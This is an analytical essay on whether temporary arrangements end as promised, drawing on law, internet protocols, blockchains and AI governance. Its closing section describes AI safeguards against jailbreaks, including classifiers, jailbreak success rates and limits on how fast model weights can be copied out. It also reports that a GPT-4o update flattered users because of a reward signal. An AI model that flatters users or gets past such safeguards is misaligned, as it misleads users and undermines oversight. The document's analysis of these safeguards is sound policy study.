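Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes a test network on which the providers of processors would at first be screened in "a centralized (trusted) environment". The network would become permissionless, meaning open to anyone, "over time". Like Bittensor's promise in 2023, the announcement specifies what would replace the interim arrangement but gives no date for the change and no test for when to make it.

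Even when the coordinator runs on a blockchain, participants still have to trust whoever screens them. Solana's computers keep a shared list of participants, but the screener decides who is on it. The screener can exclude a rival or a critic, and anyone refused cannot appeal on the blockchain. As with a rollup, it also matters whether anyone can replace the coordinator's code and how much notice they have to give.

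Screening people makes sense at first because all the participants contribute to the same model, so one who sends false results can damage everyone's work. Ethereum can check a rollup's proof with little computation, but checking a training result may mean repeating much of the work. Nous could therefore reasonably end the screening once it shows that the network can detect or tolerate a certain share of dishonest participants. It could publish that share and let outsiders test whether the network can handle it.

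It may be hard to tell when Nous has kept the promise, because the design also allows a group of trusted participants to train a model by themselves. The network could be open to everyone in principle while the organizers of every important training run admitted only people they knew. The most informative measure would be the share of computing work that goes into runs open to strangers, since a count of registered participants would not show which runs they could join.

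### A tool registry that stayed in preview

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI programs to use outside tools and data. A program that offers tools in this way is called an MCP server. An AI agent can use a server only if the agent or its developer knows where to find it, so the project opened an official registry on 8 September 2025. The registry lists servers and explains how to connect to them, but doesn't store their code.

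The maintainers launched the MCP registry as a preview. Model Context Protocol (2025) did not guarantee that the data would last and warned developers to expect changes that could break their software. *MCP Registry* (2025), the notes published with the code, added that the maintainers might wipe the database at any time and that general availability, meaning a finished service, would "follow later".

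Only the preview stage of the central registry is temporary. The registry's makers wanted a single "source of truth" and never promised to replace it with something less central. When the preview ends, the same people will probably run the same service with firmer guarantees. That is a weaker kind of promise than Bittensor's, but it matters to anyone who builds on the registry, because they risk losing data until the maintainers keep that promise.

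The final version seemed close at first. The updated *MCP Registry* (2025) records that in October 2025 the maintainers froze the registry's interface for "the next month or more" so that other developers could test it. They planned to use what they learned to prepare the final version. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project adopted a charter for the group that runs the registry. Of the seven pieces of work in the charter, only the final interface had no target date. Nobody had taken responsibility for it, and its status was "Ideating". In July the service's introductory page, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, still carried the preview warning.

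A shortage of people may explain part of the delay. The April charter named four members. Engineers from Anthropic and GitHub who had helped launch the registry had moved to emeritus status, and only one of the seven pieces of work had a named person in charge. Yet *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people had contributed to the project as a whole by its second birthday.

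MCP's maintainers have also shown that they can replace an early design. The protocol originally kept a connection open between one AI program and a tool on the same computer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, describes how the July 2026 version dropped these continuous sessions so that the protocol would work better across many machines. The next month, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed five priorities, and none of them was the registry. That roadmap covers the protocol's specification, so the omission is only weak evidence of neglect. Still, the maintainers gain little by ending the registry's preview. They would then have to protect the data and keep the interface stable, while the inconvenience of an unfinished service falls mostly on other developers.

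Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in December 2025, so the protocol no longer belongs to one AI company. The transfer did not set a date for finishing the registry or add staff to it. The registry's leaders in April came from two smaller companies, PulseMCP and Stacklok, so Anthropic was not running it day to day in any case.

The maintainers' one significant power is to block servers that contain malicious code, send spam or imitate another service, and to remove them after publication. Someone has to be able to do this, because a false listing could lead an AI agent to a program that steals its user's data. But a wrongful removal could make an honest server much harder to find.

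The design limits the damage by allowing sub-registries, which copy the official list and add or remove entries for their own users. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents one that uses the official format. If the official registry became unreliable, a sub-registry could keep running from its own copy. This makes the system fairly close to what Dricot and Pereira call softly uncentralisable. Starting a full replacement would take more work. The rules for describing a server are open to everyone, but according to the April charter, the maintainers do not intend other organizations to run the registry's own software.

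### Services that nobody called temporary

The registry also relies on a central service, GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. Developers can prove that they own a name in the registry by logging in to GitHub or through a web domain, so GitHub is convenient but not essential. The registry's makers never described GitHub as interim, so using it for years breaks no promise, and the same is true of PyPI. AI coding models may strengthen such services by favoring libraries that appear in their training data, but this differs from failing to remove a stopgap.

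Services of this kind can disappear quickly. In December 2025, Google Cloud opened a preview of its own registry, where customers could find MCP tools and turn them on or off. It announced in its *Cloud API Registry release notes* on 30 April 2026 that it would end this function, and shut it down on 30 July, less than eight months after the preview began. Customers now get the tools for a supported service automatically when they turn on the service.

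Google's registry and the official MCP registry were both previews, but only Google's closed. Google owned the whole service and could offer its customers something simpler, while the official registry lists servers from many organizations that have no other common catalogue. A preview label means that a service may change or end, but it does not commit the operator to replacing it. The release notes for Google's registry contain no such commitment, so its closure is not an example of a stopgap removed on schedule.

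AI products change so quickly that central components may often disappear because people stop needing them. If Bittensor's users moved to another network, for example, the foundation would eventually shut down its validators without ever having handed over control. The case would then belong under "dropped with no successor", even if the foundation had done a lot of work on its voting system.

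## Expiry dates and other devices meant to force an ending

The operators of the AI services above could keep control by doing nothing. Lawmakers and programmers sometimes reverse that default, so that an arrangement ends on a set date, or gradually works worse, unless somebody acts to keep it. Legislatures have used this method for centuries, with very mixed results. Programmers have used it less often, and their best results came when the replacement was already running.

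### How a sunset clause moves the burden

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts. That difference is large because passing a bill is hard. Opponents of a permanent law have to win at every stage of the legislative process to repeal it, while its supporters need to block them only once. When a temporary law reaches its end date, its supporters have to win at every stage to renew it. Elbridge Gerry argued in the first US Congress that, without an end date, the president or a single house could keep a tax law in force by blocking its repeal.

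If a bill has to clear four hurdles and has an even chance at each, a repeal or a renewal would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A permanent law would therefore survive 94% of attempts to repeal it, while a temporary law would be renewed only 6% of the time, even though opinion about the two laws was the same. The example exaggerates the effect, because legislators bargain and many would rather renew a flawed law than lose it.

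The length of the term also matters. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend effort on repealing it in its second year. But Gersen expects lobbyists to treat a ten-year law as permanent at first, so a distant expiry date does little to keep people preparing for the end.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators learn more before they decide again, which is valuable when a risk is new. But people may behave differently under a law they expect to end. They may hurry to claim a temporary benefit and put off expensive changes that a temporary law requires. The legislature then sees a stronger response to the benefit, or a weaker one to the requirement, than a permanent law would produce, so it may make the wrong decision about renewal.

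*Temporary Legislation* gives American examples of both expiry and renewal. Congress let a tax exemption for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. It renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act after an intense debate. It also kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit hardly affected hiring. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm, but bases this on examples rather than a count.

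Federal support for terrorism insurance is one of the clearer cases of a legal stopgap. After the attacks of September 2001, the companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the industry's losses for three years. Private insurers had already begun to return to the market when the law passed, but Congress has extended the program at least four times, and the 2019 extension runs to the end of 2027. The program saves money for insurers and property owners, who lobbied for it, so its survival fits the prediction that stopgaps last longer when somebody benefits financially.

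Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses are worth using. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that they harm the political process and do not give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that this argument is compelling for taxes but that Kysar applies it too broadly. Their reply seems right, because many other laws lack the well-organized beneficiaries who come back each time a tax break is up for renewal.

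### Texas's reviews of its own agencies

Texas has applied sunset clauses to its state agencies since 1977. The law abolishes each agency on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, and an agency usually comes up for review every 12 years, according to the Texas Sunset Commission, which carries out the reviews.

The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews of agencies and programs. The legislature abolished 42 of these bodies outright (7% of reviews) and another 54 (9%) while transferring their work or merging it into another agency. The commission does not report how many agencies the legislature kept, though it presumably kept the agency in most of the remaining 507 reviews.

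The share of agencies that closed must be higher than the share of reviews that ended in closure, because the same agency can be reviewed several times. If the average agency had three reviews, there were about 200 agencies, and the legislature abolished about 21% of them outright. Even this figure may overstate the effect of the reviews. The federal judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, guessed that sunset laws in general had ended only trivial regulations that legislatures would have repealed anyway.

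Nobody had promised a successor for most of these agencies, so they were also not stopgaps. The Texas record is better evidence of what happens when a legislature has to reconsider something it never called temporary. The legislature usually keeps the agency and changes its rules. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

Two Texas cases show that legislators can more easily let an agency expire when another body can do its work. In 2009 the legislature failed to pass the sunset bill for the Department of Transportation and, according to the Texas Comptroller, needed a special session to keep the department going. In 2025 it passed no sunset bill for the Lottery Commission, and the commission ended. Legislators could let the commission expire because they had moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department in a separate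 law, so Texans could still buy lottery tickets.

### Britain's temporary terrorism powers

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within about a week, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge if a minister agreed, and let ministers ban people from entering or living in Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the minister responsible, called the powers draconian. The powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

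Parliament kept renewing the powers, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. In 1983 an official review by Lord Jellicoe recommended dropping the words "Temporary Provisions" from the title because they no longer sounded credible, but Parliament kept them. Jenkins later wrote that he did not regret the Act, but would have been horrified in 1974 to learn that it would still be law nearly two decades later. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it with permanent powers, which came into force in February 2001.

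Renewal was easy because ministers put a short order before each House, whose members could accept or reject it but not amend it, and few wanted to be responsible for the next attack. If a law has a 95% chance of renewal each year, it will last 20 years on average and has about a 26% chance of surviving 26 annual votes. If the chance of renewal is about 97%, the law has even odds of surviving that many votes. An annual vote can therefore carry a real chance of defeat and still leave a temporary law in place for a generation.

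The votes had some effect. The power to exclude people from Great Britain lapsed in 1998 because ministers left it out of that year's renewal, and the permanent law required a judge, rather than a minister, to approve longer detention. But by the time Parliament made the powers permanent, violence in Northern Ireland had fallen and the emergency that had justified them had eased. The case belongs under "redefined as permanent". Nobody in 1974 had said what would replace the powers or what would count as the end of the emergency, so each renewal debate came back to whether terrorism was still a threat.

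### The European Union's message-scanning rule

EU privacy rules generally stop messaging companies from examining private messages. In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exemption that let companies choose to scan messages for child sexual abuse material. It was to apply until 3 August 2024, according to the European Commission's proposal for the first extension. A permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, was supposed to replace it by then.

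The permanent law was much more controversial because the first draft would also have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Parliament settled its negotiating position in November 2023, but the member states' governments, acting through the Council, took until November 2025. Meanwhile, the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. The Commission then asked for two more years, adding that the second extension would be unnecessary if the permanent law was in force by the April deadline.

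This time the sunset clause worked as the theory predicts, and the temporary rule ended because one house refused to renew it. Parliament offered a shorter, narrower extension, until August 2027, but talks with the Council failed on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). It also asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading*, 2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April, with no permanent law to replace it.

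The rule came back less than four months later. At the start of July, the Council sent Parliament its own version, which moved the proposal to a second reading. At that stage, opponents need a majority of all members, not just of those voting, to reject or amend a text. EDRi's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* puts this at 360 votes and points out that absent members in effect count as supporters of the text. EDRi campaigns against the scanning, but the vote count supports its complaint. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's text, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, which left the opponents 46 votes short even though they outnumbered the supporters.

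The sunset clause had put the burden on the rule's supporters, but the second-reading procedure shifted that burden to the opponents. How well an expiry date works depends on how hard it is to revive the expired rule. The opponents did gain an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which Parliament added to the text. The Council accepted the amendment and completed the adoption on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The new rule runs until 3 April 2028, three years and eight months after the original end date.

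In late 2026 the permanent law was still under negotiation, with the next round of talks due on 8 December. Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known material and particular suspects, with a judge's approval, while the Commission and the Council wanted broader powers. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports on a leaked German diplomatic letter. According to the letter, the Irish government, then chairing the Council, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and going to the leaders of its political groups. The Irish presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

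The interim rule has done fairly well on the Internet Architecture Board's first test for a short-term fix, because its scope has narrowed. But the successor under negotiation would make the exemption permanent, so the main open question is what limits the permanent version will have. The interim rule may also have slowed the talks, as ISC's store of keys slowed the adoption of DNSSEC. While companies could scan legally, those who wanted scanning had less reason to compromise. The 2026 lapse put pressure on them to agree, but the Council used that pressure to restore the interim rule before it finished the permanent one.

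### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Ethereum's developers tried to build a deadline into the software. Until 2022, miners added Ethereum's blocks by running computers that competed to solve puzzles, a method called *proof of work*. The developers had planned from early on to replace it with *proof of stake*, in which the validators described earlier put down deposits. Proof of work was therefore an interim component, although no single company ran it. Miners had a strong reason to keep it, because they earned about 13,000 new ether a day in its last years.

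In 2015 the developers added a rule that they called the difficulty bomb. Ethereum's software normally adjusted the difficulty of the puzzles so that a new block appeared about every 13 seconds. The bomb added an extra amount,

2^(⌊n/100,000⌋ − 2),

where n is the number of the block. The amount doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at normal speed. For a long time it was too small to notice, and then the ordinary adjustment could no longer keep up.

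The effect is possible to calculate. Under the rule in force from October 2017, the software raised the difficulty by 1/2048 after a block that took less than nine seconds, left it alone if the block took between nine and 18 seconds, and lowered it by another 1/2048 for each further nine seconds. Let x be the size of the bomb's extra amount, measured in units of 1/2048 of the current difficulty. The waiting time between blocks is random, and its average in seconds settles at about

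9 / ln((2 + x)/(1 + x)).

Without the bomb, x is 0 and blocks take 13 seconds. They take 22 seconds when x reaches 1 and 40 seconds when it reaches 3. These figures ignore a small correction for stray blocks. At 40 seconds per block, the network could handle only about a third as many transactions, and blocks would keep getting slower until somebody changed the software.

The developers postponed the bomb six times, by subtracting a fixed number from n before the software calculated the extra amount:

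| Upgrade | Date | Total subtracted from n |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | 3.0 million blocks |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | 5.0 million |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | 9.0 million |
| London | August 2021 | 9.7 million |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | 10.7 million |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | 11.4 million |

At 13 seconds a block, 11.4 million blocks take about four years and eight months. Proof of stake replaced proof of work on 15 September 2022.

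People still dispute whether the bomb helped. Its supporters argued that miners might otherwise have carried on with the old software, which would have been easiest. The bomb would make that software useless, so anyone who wanted to keep mining had to publish a changed version and persuade users to install it. The bomb also got everyone who ran Ethereum's software used to upgrading regularly.

Critics replied that removing the bomb took only a few lines of code. Ethereum Classic, a rival chain that had split from Ethereum in 2016, removed it in 2018. Some miners did the same in September 2022 and launched a proof-of-work copy of Ethereum within about a day of the switch. The copy attracted little use because users, exchanges and the companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins had moved to the new system, not because of the bomb.

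The bomb also created extra work. The developers misjudged when its effects would become noticeable in late 2019, and blocks were taking about 17 seconds by the end of the year. Less than a month after a regular upgrade, they needed another, Muir Glacier, solely to delay the bomb. Everyone who ran the software had to install both.

The dates give little evidence that the bomb sped up the move to proof of stake. For five years, the developers postponed the bomb whenever it was about to slow the network seriously, because proof of stake wasn't ready. The final delay was short, and the switch came at about the time the bomb would have returned. The deadline may have kept people working, but the developers had chosen the length of the delay to fit the expected date of the switch. The bomb probably did more to discourage a rebellion by miners than to hurry the developers, but that effect can't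 be measured because no rebellion became serious.

The most instructive thing about the bomb is that miners, who earned the income from the old system, didn't control it. Developers wrote the postponements, and everyone who ran the software had to accept them. The model of a paid operator predicts that miners would never have given up proof of work voluntarily, but the change didn't require their agreement. Congress, by contrast, renews the federal terrorism insurance program after hearing mostly from those who benefit from it.

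### Cardano's gradual handover

Cardano, another large blockchain, ended its founders' control of block production through an adjustable setting rather than a deadline. Its three founding organizations, the Cardano Foundation and the companies IOHK and Emurgo, produced all its blocks at first. From July 2020, a published number called d set the share of blocks reserved for their machines, so at d = 0.3 they produced 30%. The rest went to *stake pools*, independent operators whom holders of the currency backed with their coins.

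The founders could change d once every five days, and they lowered it in steps. It reached 0 on 31 March 2021, about eight months after the start, and the stake pools produced every block from then on.

Nothing in the software forced this. The founders had to sign each reduction and could have stopped at any value. By the usual standards, this was a weaker commitment than Ethereum's difficulty bomb, yet the temporary arrangement ended sooner and without a dispute, mainly because the successor was ready. IOHK had already run a test network on which stake pools earned real rewards, and more than a thousand pools were operating by the time the founders left.

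The gradual handover also made each step less risky. If pools had failed to produce their blocks when they were responsible for a tenth of the total, the founders would have noticed before the rest of the network depended on them. An operator who hands over everything on a single date gets no such warning, so a cautious one has better reasons to postpone it. The number d was also public, so outsiders could see immediately if the handover stalled. They could not track progress toward the IOTA Foundation's condition, which was that its researchers be "satisfied".

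But the handover covered only block production. The founding organizations still held the keys that could change Cardano's rules, including d, and gave up that power in stages between September 2024 and January 2025, almost four years after block production was decentralized. Bittensor's plan to hand over block production, sudo and governance together is meant to avoid this gap, but a delay in one part would hold up the others.

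### Two dates that network operators kept

The internet has had at least one successful switch on a fixed date. The ARPANET originally used a protocol called NCP, which could not connect it properly with other networks. In November 1981 Postel published a plan to move every host to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. During the changeover, a few relay machines that supported both protocols would pass messages between hosts that had switched and hosts that hadn't. Nobody had introduced NCP as temporary, so the relays were the interim component.

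The managers of the ARPANET controlled the machines that carried its traffic and could set them to refuse NCP. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP, later recalled that they did this for a day in the middle of 1982, and for two days that autumn, to show the remaining sites that they were serious. From December 1982 David Smallberg, a researcher in California, tested every week or so which hosts accepted TCP connections, and published the results until late February. The managers had announced the date of the switch more than a year in advance. Some hosts missed it, but the network switched within months of that date.

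Postel's timetable for domain names slipped repeatedly only a year or two later, even though it involved many of the same sites. The difference is that the managers could turn NCP off, while nobody at the time was cutting off sites that kept using the old host table. The 1983 switch also involved only a few hundred hosts, nearly all dependent on US government money, so no one could repeat it today to move the internet to IPv6.

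The 6bone, a smaller network, ended in an even more orderly way. Engineers set it up in 1996 to test IPv6 and lent participants a block of addresses. A 1998 document stated that these addresses were temporary and that participants would eventually have to change them. Regional registries began handing out normal IPv6 addresses in 1999. In March 2004, Robert Fink and Robert Hinden published a plan to issue no new 6bone addresses after the start of that year and to close the network on 6 June 2006, and it closed on that date.

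Hardly anyone outside network engineering remembers the 6bone, which makes it a good example of the successful stopgaps that lists of famous cases leave out. It was also easy to end, because its users were mostly engineers who knew they were taking part in a test, they could get permanent addresses elsewhere, and nobody made much money from it.

### Why some dates hold

The endings differ in four ways that a builder could plan for:

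| Case | Who could postpone the end | What postponing took | Successor ready at the date | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agencies | Legislature | A bill for each agency | Sometimes | Agency ended |
| British terrorism powers | Ministers and Parliament | A short order each year | No | Powers ended |
| EU scanning rule | Commission, Council and Parliament | A new regulation | No | Exemption ended |
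| Ethereum's difficulty bomb | Developers and everyone running the software | A software upgrade | Not until 2022 | Network slowed down |
| Cardano's block production | The founders | Not signing the next step | Yes | Founders kept their share |
| ARPANET switch | Network's managers | An announcement | Mostly | NCP stopped when the managers turned it off |
| 6bone | Internet engineers | A new agreement | Yes | Permission to use the addresses ended |

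In these seven cases, the outcome tracked whether a working successor existed much more closely than whether the ending was automatic. Of the three endings that happened on or near the planned date, two, on the ARPANET and Cardano, needed somebody to act. Ethereum's difficulty bomb was the most automatic device, and its developers postponed it six times. Where there was no working successor, legislators and developers renewed the old arrangement, often for good reasons. Seven cases chosen because people have written about them can't establish a rule, but the same pattern appears in Bitcoin's checkpoints and in ICANN's temporary store of keys.

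An expiry date is still useful when the successor is late because it forces a decision, though that decision may well be to continue. The EU's deadline made Parliament and the Council vote on an exemption that would otherwise have continued without a vote, and they narrowed it. An operator doesn't have to justify an arrangement in this way if it simply continues, as the US Commerce Department's oversight of internet names did after its "outside" date in 2000.

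Postponement should therefore take some effort, and that effort should fall on the right people. British ministers could renew the terrorism powers so easily that the expiry date lost most of its force. A builder could make each extension shorter than the last, or require a larger majority to approve it. A law with a 95% chance of renewal each year lasts 20 years on average, but if that chance fell by ten percentage points after each renewal, the law would last about four. Making renewal harder is risky when the interim component protects people, because a small group could then end the protection by refusing to vote for an extension.

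## The record of provisional AI safety measures and oversight

Most of the stopgaps described so far were powers that an operator had promised to give up. AI companies and governments have also introduced *provisional safety measures*, which are AI safeguards or oversight arrangements that they describe as temporary, precautionary or a bridge to something else. The danger with these is often that they will end too soon. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later, so the outcomes of many are not yet known.

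### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. All its models ran under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" in a statement quoted in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

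Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it did not yet know whether Opus 4 could give people with a basic scientific education significant help to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could not rule this out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests.

The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the safeguards. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic listed forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed. Anthropic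 also paid outsiders to report "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording requests that reliably get past all the protections, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a report.

More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, including a requirement that two people approve access. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes (a hypothetical size), a thief could copy them in about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second but would need about 185 days at one megabit a second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

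Anthropic could end these measures if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it never reached that conclusion. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February post that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Ending the measures therefore required evidence that nobody knew how to produce in time.

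Later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, carried the same protections, though the smaller Haiku 4.5 ran under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then committed the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models with this ability. The safeguards therefore belong under "redefined as permanent", and making them permanent was probably the right decision. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that an early version of the classifiers cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic expected the released version to have lower overhead.

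On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the ASL-3 announcement to 22 May, eight days after the change. Anthropic reasoned that a jailbreak could give many people access to an unguarded model, while only a few employees could steal one. This is plausible for biological weapons, but because Anthropic changed the standard before it took effect, the company never had to meet the original wording.

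### The pledge to pause

The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

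This pledge is a borderline case. Any pause would have been temporary, but Anthropic did not call the pledge itself temporary. The pledge was an interim step toward rules that would bind everyone, in the sense that Anthropic hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws, and expected the safeguards for the most capable models to need help from governments.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons:

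- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action.
- The US political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The argument for these changes was that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive made a similar point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

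A pledge to pause is meant to bind a company that later changes its mind. It matters most when competitors are moving ahead, since a company that is far in front could stop even without a pledge. Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen this problem. Its argument may still be correct, depending on whether the risk from its own models is larger than the extra risk from leaving the frontier to others. Neither side has a good way to measure that.

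Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if an equally advanced competitor has weak safeguards, which is the kind of race in which people most wanted a pause.

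Some later changes tightened the policy. Anthropic's change log (2026) records that version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which is a much weaker assurance than a duty to pause. But version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

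The pledge belongs under "dropped with no successor". California, New York and the EU now require leading AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but this does not oblige all of them to stop in the circumstances the pledge described. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model predicts that people who expect to abandon a burdensome commitment will do so early, and Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had forced the company to stop anything. But a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would do harm would have done the same.

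### Training on human preferences

The oldest provisional measure here is a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues set it out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). For a language model, it usually works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
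3. They train the first model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model learns scores r that fit the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 points more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The method is appealing because people can often recognize good behaviour that they could not write a rule for. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

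RLHF is limited because people can reward only what they can judge. If they don't notice that an answer is wrong, they may reward it and teach the model to give more answers like it. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in *Our Approach to Alignment Research* (2022). RLHF was its main technique, but it did not expect the method to be enough for AI with general human-level ability. It hoped to build on RLHF by having AI systems help people judge answers. In one such proposal, *debate*, two models argue for different answers and point out each other's mistakes. In another, *amplification*, models split a hard question into parts that a person can check.

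Builders expect to keep a building block, so it is not quite a stopgap, but OpenAI did give a date for finding something better. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

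RLHF had meanwhile become the basis of a large business. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Companies had an immediate commercial reason to use RLHF, whereas a way of checking work that people can't judge would mostly be useful later.

Laboratories have since added other sources of feedback. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced a method in which a model judges the harmfulness of answers against a written list of principles. The company still trains its models on a public "constitution". OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, teaches models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. For mathematics and programming, companies often base rewards on automatic checks of the answers. DeepSeek used such rewards to train its R1 model, released in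 January 2025, but a later stage of training still used models of human preferences.

Training models on user approval also continued to cause the kind of problem early researchers expected. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began flattering users excessively. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It is still unclear whether RLHF will prove temporary. For part of the training, companies have shifted the judging from paid raters to AI models and the staff who write the principles those models apply. This makes feedback cheaper and more consistent, but it does not by itself let people check answers they don't understand, which is why people wanted a successor to RLHF.

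### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to have outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their models' weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. According to the document, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This exit condition was unusually clear, but nobody in particular was responsible for meeting it.

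President Biden added testing and reporting requirements by executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Congress did not pass a law to replace the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, although companies may have kept sensible precautions secret. Some of the practices outlasted the Biden administration. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing.

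The commitments formally remain open because the federal government never adopted the regulations that were supposed to end them. In practice, a company can fall short of them without any official having to decide whether they still apply, whereas a temporary law is either in force or not.

### China's Interim Measures

Seven Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Companies whose public AI services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services.

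The measures are titled "interim" but have no expiry date or named successor. The most likely replacement was a general AI law, which appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Regulators instead added narrower rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content.

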